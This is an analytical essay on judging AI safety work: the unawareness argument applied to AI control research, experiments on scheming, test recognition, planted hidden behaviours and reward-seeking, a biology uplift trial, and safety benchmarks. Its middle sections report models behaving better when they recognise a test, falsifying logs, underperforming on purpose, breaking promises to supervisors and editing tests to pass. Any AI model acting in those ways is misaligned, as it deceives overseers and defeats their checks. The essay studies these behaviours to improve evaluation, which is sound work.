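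One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every weighting in *P*, which is the maximality rule again. The strategies are compared under one weighting at a time, so if *P* contains two weightings, a strategy that scores 2 and 8 under them is better than one that scores 1 and 7, although their ranges overlap almost entirely. Uncertainty that affects both strategies equally therefore doesn't prevent us from ranking them.

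Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 under both of two weightings, strategy A scores 1 under both, and strategy B scores 5 under one and −5 under the other. Under the rule, A is definitely better than doing nothing, while B is not. Yet A and B are incomparable, so there is no reason to choose A over B. DiGiovanni concludes that whether a strategy is better than doing nothing may be the wrong question.

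### The AI control example

DiGiovanni applies the method to *AI control*, research on using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He considers four futures. In "Rogue", AI systems disempower humanity, lock in their own values and colonise space. In "Benevolent" and "Malevolent", humans with relatively good or bad values lock in those values and colonise space. "Other" covers everything else, including futures in which nobody from Earth colonises space. He assumes that this research changes only how likely each future is, not how good it is.

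| Future | Change in probability due to the work | Value of the future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogue | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | Whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

He says he made these numbers up, and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. Control research could reduce the chance of a takeover by two percentage points, or raise it by one if the research speeds up AI progress, makes companies complacent or draws researchers away from something better. The values overlap because some human rulers might be worse than some AI systems, and because alien civilisations might fill the space humanity leaves empty.

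The net effect is found by multiplying the change in each future's probability by that future's value, then adding the results. His post works out six cases within the ranges. The table below also includes the change for Malevolent, which is calculated from the other changes.

| Case | Change: Rogue | Change: Benevolent | Change: Malevolent | Change: Other | Value: Rogue | Value: Benevolent | Value: Malevolent | Value: Other | Net effect |
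| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.020 | +0.0100 | +0.001 | +0.0090 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.0058 |
| 2 | −0.020 | +0.0100 | +0.001 | +0.0090 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.0122 |
| 3 | −0.005 | +0.0100 | +0.005 | −0.0100 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 4 | +0.005 | +0.0100 | +0.005 | −0.0200 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 5 | −0.002 | +0.0020 | 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.0010 |
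| 6 | −0.002 | +0.0004 | 0.000 | +0.0016 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.0003 |

Cases 1 and 2 concern *outcome robustness*, or whether the intended outcome is worth achieving. In both cases, the work cuts the chance of a takeover by two percentage points, and only the value of a benevolent human future differs. The work breaks even when that value is 1.42, about twice the value of the AI-run future. The value has to be that high because only half of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Benevolent, and nearly all the rest goes to futures worth nothing.

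The other four cases concern *implementation robustness*, which is whether the work moves the target in the intended direction without doing as much harm elsewhere as it does good. In case 4, control research raises the chance of a takeover instead of lowering it. Under the other assumptions of cases 3 and 4, the research has to lower that chance by more than 0.4 points to do more good than harm, because it also reduces the chance of fairly good futures in the Other category.

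Takeover risk falls by the same amount in cases 5 and 6. In case 5, all of the probability removed from takeover goes to Benevolent, while in case 6 only a fifth does and the rest goes to futures worse than a takeover, such as a war with new weapons of mass destruction. The work has positive value only if at least 37.5% of that probability goes to Benevolent.

These calculations are correct, but they illustrate the empirical premise more than they support it. The results include both signs because DiGiovanni chose ranges that allow either. The real disagreement is over whether the ranges should be that wide. Greaves and William MacAskill argue against such wide ranges in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They think no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni replies that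 they greatly underestimate the potential for backfire. The mechanisms in the previous section support him to the extent that they make harm a realistic possibility for much safety work, but they give little indication of how large that harm might be.

### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

The most common reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so a person can ignore them and act on what they can estimate. MacAskill says this about the effects of changing who is born. But that is the driver's situation, where there are no reasons on either side. In complex cluelessness there are specific reasons on both sides, and being unable to tell which are stronger does not show that they are equally strong.

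DiGiovanni also argues that discovering a new consequence should change one's view of the undiscovered ones, as in the digital minds example, and that this breaks the symmetry. One reader, Robi Rahman, saw this as good news, because if people can learn from a discovery which way their estimates are biased, they can correct the estimates and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that discoveries suggest corrections in several directions at once, so the overall correction is ambiguous.

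Rahman's point is better than this answer suggests. A person can start by estimating the net value of the unknown effects at zero and revise that estimate later, just as a gambler can treat a coin as fair until it lands heads twenty times. The broken symmetry is therefore no objection to starting from zero. DiGiovanni needs the stronger claim that no starting estimate, and no revision of it, is more reasonable than the alternatives. That claim is plausible for the effects of AI control on the whole future of the universe, but it is a judgement about that case and does not follow from unawareness alone.

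### Do best guesses beat chance?

Other critics accept that the unknown effects may not cancel out, but think intuition accounts for enough of them to be worth following. Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, points to forecasters who do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions without listing every possible cause. On this view, if the same kind of thinking is even slightly reliable about which actions are best, an altruist should act on it.

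For someone with precise beliefs, slight reliability is enough. A 51% chance that a project helps makes it worth doing if the possible harm is no larger than the benefit. DiGiovanni denies that anyone can justify the 51%. There is no direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences track the truth, and they may instead reflect the biases that determine which ideas occur to people. The forecasting record is some evidence to the contrary, but he thinks it is unclear how much it should count. In his view, someone who says 51% could just as well say 45% or 55%.

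The forecasting record does seem a poor guide to questions about the very distant future. Forecasters have been scored on events such as the end of a war or the result of an election, but never on whether a policy improved the next million years. The record is a much better guide to the early steps in a theory of change, such as whether a bill will pass or a company will adopt a safeguard.

Greaves and MacAskill make a more basic objection. They imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wants to improve the far future, but who would probably have overlooked the benefits of science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead. They agree that people today may be in a similar position, but they do not think unawareness raises a fundamentally new problem, because people also lack information about outcomes under ordinary uncertainty and still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni argues that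 the two cases differ because under ordinary uncertainty a person can at least specify the outcomes, as someone betting on a die knows the six possibilities. The medieval altruist could not have put a sensible value on "everything I have not thought of", having no description of what it included.

### Do incomparable options break the rules of rational choice?

If options can be incomparable, a person may seem open to exploitation by a *money pump*, a series of swaps that each look permissible but leave the person with something definitely worse than they had. Suppose A+ is slightly better than A, and B is incomparable to both. Someone who starts with A+ can accept a swap for B, since neither is better, and then swap B for A for the same reason, ending up with A instead of A+.

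DiGiovanni replies that the person can refuse the second swap. They have no preference between A and B, so remembering how they got B and keeping it doesn't conflict with their preferences. The money pump works only if people must treat each choice as if the earlier ones had never happened, and he finds that assumption much less plausible than his own premises. This is a good defence, but it requires someone with incomparable options to keep track of their history in a way that others don't have to.

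Another objection is that people have to choose something, so they must compare their options. But having to choose does not give them an impartial reason for their choice. A person might choose to work on AI safety because they enjoy it or promised a friend, and neither reason concerns the long-run future.

A subtler objection concerns deference to a better-informed self. DiGiovanni's critics borrow a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which a coin flip decides which of two incomparable prizes goes into which of two boxes, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box seems the obvious choice, since it offers the same chance of each prize plus a dollar. But anyone who looked inside would no longer prefer it, because a dollar is too little to make either prize better than the other. The person therefore prefers the left box while knowing that they wouldn't if they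 were better informed.

DiGiovanni answers that principles of deference do not explain why one action would have better expected consequences than another. This answer is awkward for him because his normative premise also appeals to an idealised self. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) argues that, since the premise is already about a better-informed evaluator's verdict, a person may be able to reach that verdict indirectly, without weighing the consequences.

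That essay was one of 76 entries to a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that first prize went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who tried to show that DiGiovanni's own rule permits some comparisons. Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026) relies on the possibility of choosing at random. Suppose that the evidence allows a claim X to have any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and that the options are as follows:

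| Option | Expected value if X has probability 0.1 | Expected value if X has probability 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receive 100 if X is true | 10 | 90 |
| Receive 100 if X is false | 90 | 10 |
| Receive 40 for certain | 40 | 40 |
| Toss a coin to choose between the two bets | 50 | 50 |

Neither bet is better than the certain 40 under every distribution, but the coin toss is, because it is worth 50 whatever the probability of X. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an action isn't the best available under any distribution in the set, some random mixture of other actions is better than it under all of them. So even someone who accepts the maximality rule can sometimes justify a preference on impartial grounds.

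This is a counterexample to the claim that no action is ever better than another, but it is hard to use. Thornley proposed a quick test for finding such actions. A $5 donation, for example, would fail if careful reflection could never show it to be better than both a $4.99 donation and a $5.01 donation. A commenter pointed out that a donation can fail this test without being worse than either alternative, and Thornley agreed that the test does not work. The remaining test, whether reflection could ever show an action to be the best available, is much harder to apply.

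Clifton, one of the judges, had a different reservation, which Aldred and Tremlett published with the results. He noted that an action can be best under one admissible probability distribution and terrible under another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution, while leaving to campaign for a pause might be best under another. He did not think that being best under only some distributions was enough to override other moral considerations.

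Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), which shared second prize, argues against the maximality rule itself. In its example, a group of beings faces a lifetime of torture, and one can either do nothing or take an action whose expected effect ranges, depending on the probability distribution used, from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under the maximality rule the two options are incomparable, because doing nothing is better under a single distribution. Trivial evidence that ruled out the extra nanosecond would then turn complete indecision into a firm preference for acting. Vinding proposes that one action can be better than another to a degree, so that a single distribution with the opposite ranking doesn't make them incomparable.

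The example makes it hard to accept maximality as a complete account of impartial reasons. One commenter fairly suggested that the example draws some of its force from ordinary moral duties to prevent torture, but a version about money would still be uncomfortable. The example helps less with AI safety, where the range is less lopsided. In DiGiovanni's six cases, the largest loss is about twice the largest gain. He and Clifton both doubt that a graded rule would give an answer in practice, because the ends of the range are too vague to compare.

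None of the entries significantly changed the judges' minds, and the judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000. This is weak evidence of the argument's strength, because the judges were DiGiovanni himself; Clifton, who had helped develop the argument; and Mogensen, who had published an earlier argument of the same kind.

### Is everyone always in this position?

People are unaware of most possible consequences of their actions, and nobody can work out everything that follows from what they already know. If this made options impossible to compare, it would seem to rule out everyday choices such as taking a train to work. Ben West's *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026) develops a version of this reply. When a new argument changes West's mind, he often already knew all the relevant facts but had not connected them. He therefore treats his estimates as what a limited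 reasoner has worked out so far, and a new argument as the result of a calculation he had not yet done.

DiGiovanni accepts that ordinary choices involve the same kinds of limitation as choices about the impartial good, but thinks they do so to a lesser degree. In DiGiovanni's view, options become incomparable only when the judgment of which is better depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. People can trust their intuitions about commuting because they understand how trains work and have made thousands of successful journeys. They have neither a deep understanding of the mechanisms nor a record of success when it comes to promoting the impartial good.

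This is a reasonable place to draw a line, but many cases fall in between, because understanding and past success both come in degrees and AI safety strategies vary a lot in both. A team that patches a known security flaw in a data centre knows roughly what effect the patch will have over the next year. A campaign to change how a government thinks about superintelligence is much closer to the cosmic case.

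### If the goal is only to prevent a catastrophe this century

The argument applies to impartial altruism and to other values concerned with very distant effects. Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) discusses the natural thought that if the argument is right, there is no good reason to do anything, so one may as well assume that it is wrong. DiGiovanni replies that other reasons for action would remain, such as honesty and compassion. A wish to protect people alive now and their children could also remain a reason to act.

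Someone with this more limited goal does not need to know whether human rule would be better for the universe than AI rule, or what aliens would do with the space. Outcome robustness is no longer a problem, because the goal is simply to avoid the catastrophe. Three of the six cases in DiGiovanni's table have a negative net effect, but only case 4 raises the chance of an AI takeover. In case 2, the work achieves the limited goal and counts as harmful only because the humans who stay in charge use the future worse than the AI would have. The six cases are illustrations, not a random sample, so the count is not evidence that control research works, but it does show that much of the difficulty comes from valuing distant futures.

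The limited goal still needs a careful definition. In case 3, the chance of an AI takeover falls by half a point while the chance of permanent rule by malevolent humans rises by the same amount. If both count as catastrophes, the changes cancel out. In case 6, by contrast, the combined risk of takeover and extinction would fall by 0.04 points even if the whole increase in Other were human extinction by war.

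Implementation robustness remains a problem because the estimated effect on takeover risk still runs from a two-point reduction to a one-point increase. Under the maximality rule, control research is therefore no better than doing nothing. To someone willing to weigh the two ends against each other, the work would look harmful only if the bad end got more than two-thirds of the weight. DiGiovanni would call any such weighting arbitrary. He argues that even near-term events, such as the arrival of superintelligence, are too unfamiliar for people to predict how their efforts would affect those events.

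His case is much weaker for this goal, however. He explains the bad end of the range mostly by kinds of backfire that people have already named, and these would happen within years and inside organisations that people can observe. For example, if companies that adopt control methods then relax their other precautions, researchers with access to those companies could find out and change what they work on.

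## Laboratory experiments on safety methods

Researchers can easily test a safety method by copying a model, applying the method to one copy and giving both copies the same test. If the treated copy misbehaves less often, over enough runs to rule out chance, the method caused the difference, because nothing else changed. Doctors can't make such a direct comparison because they have no identical copies of their patients. Nobody can make one for a whole safety project either, since that would require observing the same century with and without the project.

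The result is narrow, however. It shows that a method reduced one kind of misbehaviour in one model on one test. Anyone who concludes that the method lowers the risk of catastrophe is also assuming that:

- the model behaves in deployment as it did in the test;
- the method will still work on stronger models;
- the method works on faults that arise by accident, if the researchers planted the fault themselves;
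- developers will adopt the method and use it properly.

Experiments can check parts of these assumptions, and several recent ones have.

### Karnofsky's four problems

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay on measuring AI safety, Karnofsky wished the field were more like car safety. Crash tests give engineers a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash. If the tests miss a fault, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. He gave four reasons why tests of AI might be less informative.

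Good behaviour is hard to tell from the appearance of it, which he calls the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. If a training method makes deception rarer in tests, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving people or at judging when they would catch it.

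The King Lear problem is that an AI system might behave well only for as long as people have the power to switch it off, much as Lear's daughters flattered him only until he gave them his kingdom. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed engines to control their emissions only during laboratory tests. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Regulators can test a car on the road, but nobody should test an AI system by giving it a real opportunity to disempower humanity.

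His other two problems are about how capable the models are. The "lab mice" problem is that models in 2022 were too weak to show most of the behaviour that worried him, so studying them was like studying human medicine using only mice. The "first contact" problem is that methods that work on roughly human-level systems might fail on far more capable ones without anyone noticing.

The lab mice problem has eased the most, as Karnofsky expected. Researchers can now observe leading models misleading people in tests. He also wanted researchers to deliberately train models to deceive, so that the behaviour would appear while it was still fairly harmless. They now do this routinely, but faults trained in on purpose may not resemble those that arise naturally.

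### When a model recognises the test

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried training models against *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues an aim while misleading the people in charge. Their tests tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model records readings above a permitted limit and can avoid a penalty by falsifying the logs. In another, it learns that a high score on a quiz will block its deployment, and the researchers check whether it underperforms on purpose.

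The results of laboratory experiments on safety methods are hard to interpret because models sometimes recognised the tests. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and removing this reasoning could make covert actions more common.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it treats 20% of runs as tests, researchers will see misbehaviour in 8% of all runs. Now suppose that safety training only raises the share it treats as tests to 80%. Researchers will see misbehaviour in 2% of runs and may conclude that the training removed three-quarters of the problem, although the model would still misbehave just as often in situations it treats as real.

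*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, tracks "metagaming" during the training of OpenAI's o3 model. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model, when this goes beyond what the scenario itself contains. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, before any safety training, the share of alignment test runs in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests.

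They then compared this model with the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. On the log test, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. If recognising the test had caused the good behaviour, metagaming should have stayed common, so this looks like a real improvement. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that the model may have learned to leave such reasoning out of the text it writes before acting. On the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. The comparison covers everything OpenAI did to the model between the two versions, so it cannot isolate the effect of any single method.

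Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that some misbehaviour in tests is a performance for researchers who seem to expect it. In other cases, recognition may hardly matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. The size and even the direction of the distortion therefore seem to depend on the model and the test.

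Developers can at least look for signs of the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar for all but one set of tests, but the report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that, in six models, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the models' internal activity. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

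Telling models that they are in real use does not solve this. In the *Sycophancy* experiments, models given that instruction still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. More realistic scenarios would help only up to a point. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that probably nobody is giving to models yet. A well-informed model given such a task would have good reason to suspect a test. The assumption that test behaviour carries over to deployment is therefore weakest for the most dangerous situations, much as Karnofsky feared.

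### Searching for planted faults

An auditing method is meant to find hidden faults in a model, but researchers can only score it if they know what the faults are. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that when misalignment arises naturally, the faults are often unknown. Researchers therefore plant a fault and test whether others can find it. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, teams searched one model for a planted objective.

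*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained four models to have each one. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

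The auditor was an AI agent that questioned the model and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which had a second AI write many fragments of text for the model to continue.

The average combines very different results. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations, its gains were modest, and they largely disappeared when the researchers used the stronger training against confession. Tools that examine a model's internal workings also helped more on document-trained models. With the milder training against confession, they raised average success on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on conversation-trained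 ones.

These models had the same faults and the same starting point, so the way researchers planted a fault strongly affected whether a tool could find it. A fault that arises by accident might resemble either kind of planted fault, or neither. The agent also had information that a real auditor lacks, namely that there was something to find. If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a fault.

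In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. They took 80 published models with a hidden decision rule, such as when to buy a car, and planted the same rules again with a different training method. The published versions had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their reasoning looked much less natural. Retraining repaired much of this damage. Across 19 models from another collection, one tool for reading a model's internal activity worked better the more the model resembled the original.

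Damage of this kind makes a tool look worse than it would on a healthy model. Other side effects make tools look better. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves traces that researchers can easily read from a model's internal activity. Nobody knows which effect is larger for a given tool, so its success rate on planted faults is a poor estimate of its success rate on natural ones. The rate is better evidence for comparing tools, but even the ranking can change with how researchers plant the fault.

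*AuditBench* is also relevant to whether developers would use a method well. Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent, which used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

### Does the model follow its grader?

A model that has learned to aim for a high score looks the same as an aligned model as long as its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards the right behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

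They changed this belief by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested.

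Both copies then took a coding test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needs the tool to finish. The researchers did this with versions of o3 saved early and late in its capabilities training, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
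| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewards finishing. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made the difference. Such a model might be honest mainly when a situation looks like a test of honesty, so honesty tests in general could overstate how honest a model is. Findings can also go out of date quickly, since a reassuring result from the early version would have been a poor guide to the same model later in training.

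A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also used coding style choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, the grader's influence grew during training, though the increase was unclear on some. The balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the late version was simply more responsive to whatever the documents described.

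Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target every time. On three other tests, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this error to the model, which had learned its role least well. Their explanation may be right, but a check on known cases is less convincing when researchers explain away the failures.

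Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a better check. Redwood had separately trained them by rewarding them for passing coding tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one model, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood had the impression that the first model had absorbed the training more deeply, which fits these figures. Both models developed the cheating during training instead of copying it from examples, so this check is closer to a test on natural faults than one that uses planted faults.

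The evidence on o3 still comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training extensively before the method worked reliably. If they found no reward-seeking in a new model, they would not know whether the model had none or the method needed more adjustment. Future models might notice that someone had altered their beliefs.

### A randomised trial of AI help in biology

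Some dangers depend on what people can do with AI, and a randomised trial can measure this directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters (77 people). Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

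Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted in a survey that 27% would complete them with AI and 12% without.

AI may still have helped participants in the trial. So few people succeeded that the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

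Computer-based tests had suggested more danger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, participants struggled to get accurate advice for some tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The computer-based tests made the danger look larger than it was, so a gap between testing and real use does not always hide risk.

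The trial's result started to become outdated before the trial ended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the study, counts four new leading models released during the trial. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. A year later, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5. Users may also have become better at getting help from AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for leading models.

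The same design could test a safeguard by giving one group a model with its safety filters on and another group the same model with them off. The trial would be informative only if the unfiltered model helped people, and it would have to be large. If 6.6% of people succeeded without filters, researchers would need about 670 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that halved that rate. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

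Even a large and precise trial would measure only one part of the risk. The trial did not require participants to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and it did not test whether AI helps experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That doubling is the forecasters' judgement and not something the trial would measure.

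### Would stricter research norms help?

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of conduct for studies like these, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, with eight principles. Among other things, researchers should publish their plans and materials, report failures as well as successes, have independent teams check major claims, and say what would make them update a claim. The requirements grow with the stakes. Someone exploring an idea mainly has to label conjectures and track uncertainties, while a claim used to justify deploying a system normally has to meet all eight principles.

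In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person classified the papers, but the finding suggests independent checks are uncommon.

The code would do most to make the experimental results more reliable. For example, if Højmark and colleagues had published their plan in advance and reported every version of the documents they tried, readers could judge how much the result depends on the version they chose. The code would also help with planted faults, because different teams would plant them in different ways, and a tool that worked on all of them would be more likely to work on a natural fault. Redwood's two models already served this purpose for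 the reward-seeking study.

Clearer definitions would help too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that researchers studying scheming have failed to specify what would count as observing it, and that a model that is only following instructions is much less worrying than one that forms harmful goals without being told to. In the log test, where o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of runs before safety training, the developer's instructions strongly push the model to pursue a goal. The 95.2% figure would be easier to interpret if researchers had to say in advance how they would distinguish scheming from obedience.

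The code helps less with judging whether test results will hold in deployment. Outside teams can write different tests, so a model that recognises one team's style may not recognise another's, but no team can give a model a real opportunity to take power. The code also cannot show that a method will work on stronger models. It can require researchers to state which models a result covers and when to repeat the experiment, which would at least stop people from relying on old results.

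Adoption would remain a problem for the code as well as for the methods. A company that pays for hostile checks of its own claims may fall behind rivals that do not, so Navaie suggests that conferences, funders and regulators require such checks. Companies also have little time for long studies, because they typically plan to release a model between a few days and a few weeks after its training ends, according to METR. METR suggests running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. This would work only if a company can still strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do for copies that other people have already downloaded.

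## What safety benchmarks measure and leave out

Many of the quick tests that companies run on a new model are benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can apply in the same way to many models. For example, a safety benchmark might contain several hundred harmful requests, and a model's score would be the percentage it refuses.

A safety benchmark score measures real-world harm only indirectly. Suppose researchers worry that AI will help someone carry out an attack. They decide which kinds of help are dangerous and write requests for them. They collect the model's answers, have another AI model label each one as safe or harmful, and calculate the percentage of safe answers. This percentage is a good guide to the risk of attacks only if real attackers would make similar requests, the labels are right, and the harmful answers would help an attacker.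 It also matters whether a refusal would stop an attacker, who could rephrase the request or switch to another model.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) call this a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score, which measures how offensive its text is, does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

### What 210 benchmarks test

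Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already know and understand the risks they test:

| What the benchmark tests | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known risks, specified in advance | 170 (81%) | Whether fixed prompts lead a model to write offensive text |
| New forms of known risks | 33 (16%) | An automated search for new ways around a model's safeguards |
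| Documented problems that safety testing usually ignores | 5 (2%) | How a model copes with data unlike its training data |
| Unforeseen problems | 2 (1%) | Harmful behaviour that emerges when several models interact |

They classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as signs of a trend. Their definition of safety includes bias and privacy, so many of the benchmarks have little to do with catastrophe.

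The five benchmarks in the third row address known gaps, and the two in the last row are meant to find unknown ones. For one of these two, language models wrote large numbers of test questions. The questions revealed behaviour that the benchmark's creators had not anticipated, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The last row has so few benchmarks partly because researchers have to write a benchmark's tasks and scoring rule in advance, so they usually need to know what they are looking for. Open-ended work, such as audits in which an AI agent questions a model, is mostly not counted, so the field searches for unforeseen problems more than the table suggests. But a model could do well on all 170 benchmarks in the first row and still have a dangerous fault that none of them covers. Only 34% of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out, so readers often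 aren't warned of this.

The scoring also discards information. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail, so an insulting joke and working instructions for a nerve agent could each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Of all the benchmarks, 68% test single exchanges, although someone seeking dangerous help could keep a conversation going for hours.

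### Correcting for how common the requests are

A failure rate is the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse. It doesn't show how often users would receive harmful answers, because some requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

Estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

The paper applies the method to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, which refused 84.8% of test prompts about violence and extremism. Such content makes up 0.79% of queries in WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots. Multiplying the share of prompts the model did not refuse by the share of such queries gives an estimated frequency of 0.152 × 0.0079 = 0.0012, or about one query in 830. The main text prints a figure almost ten times as high because its table swaps the refusal rates and results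 for violence and sexual content. The appendix lists them correctly.

Sexual content makes up 5.93% of real queries and has a refusal rate of 80.6%, so about one real query in 87 would get a harmful sexual response (0.194 × 0.0593 = 0.0115). Users would receive harmful sexual content almost ten times as often as violent content, even though the two refusal rates differ by only four percentage points.

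The correction is useful for common harms, but it assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test prompts. It is a poor guide to catastrophes because it leaves out severity. A request for help with a dangerous pathogen would rank near the bottom because few people make one. Those few may also be persistent. If a model refuses 84.8% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has an 81% chance of getting at least one answer.

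Severity can be added as another factor, as Yu and colleagues do for copyright. They consider a platform with about 1,000 daily users and multiply five rough estimates:

- 0.6% of the relevant requests get past the model's safeguards
- about 1% of queries are of this kind
- about 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit or payment
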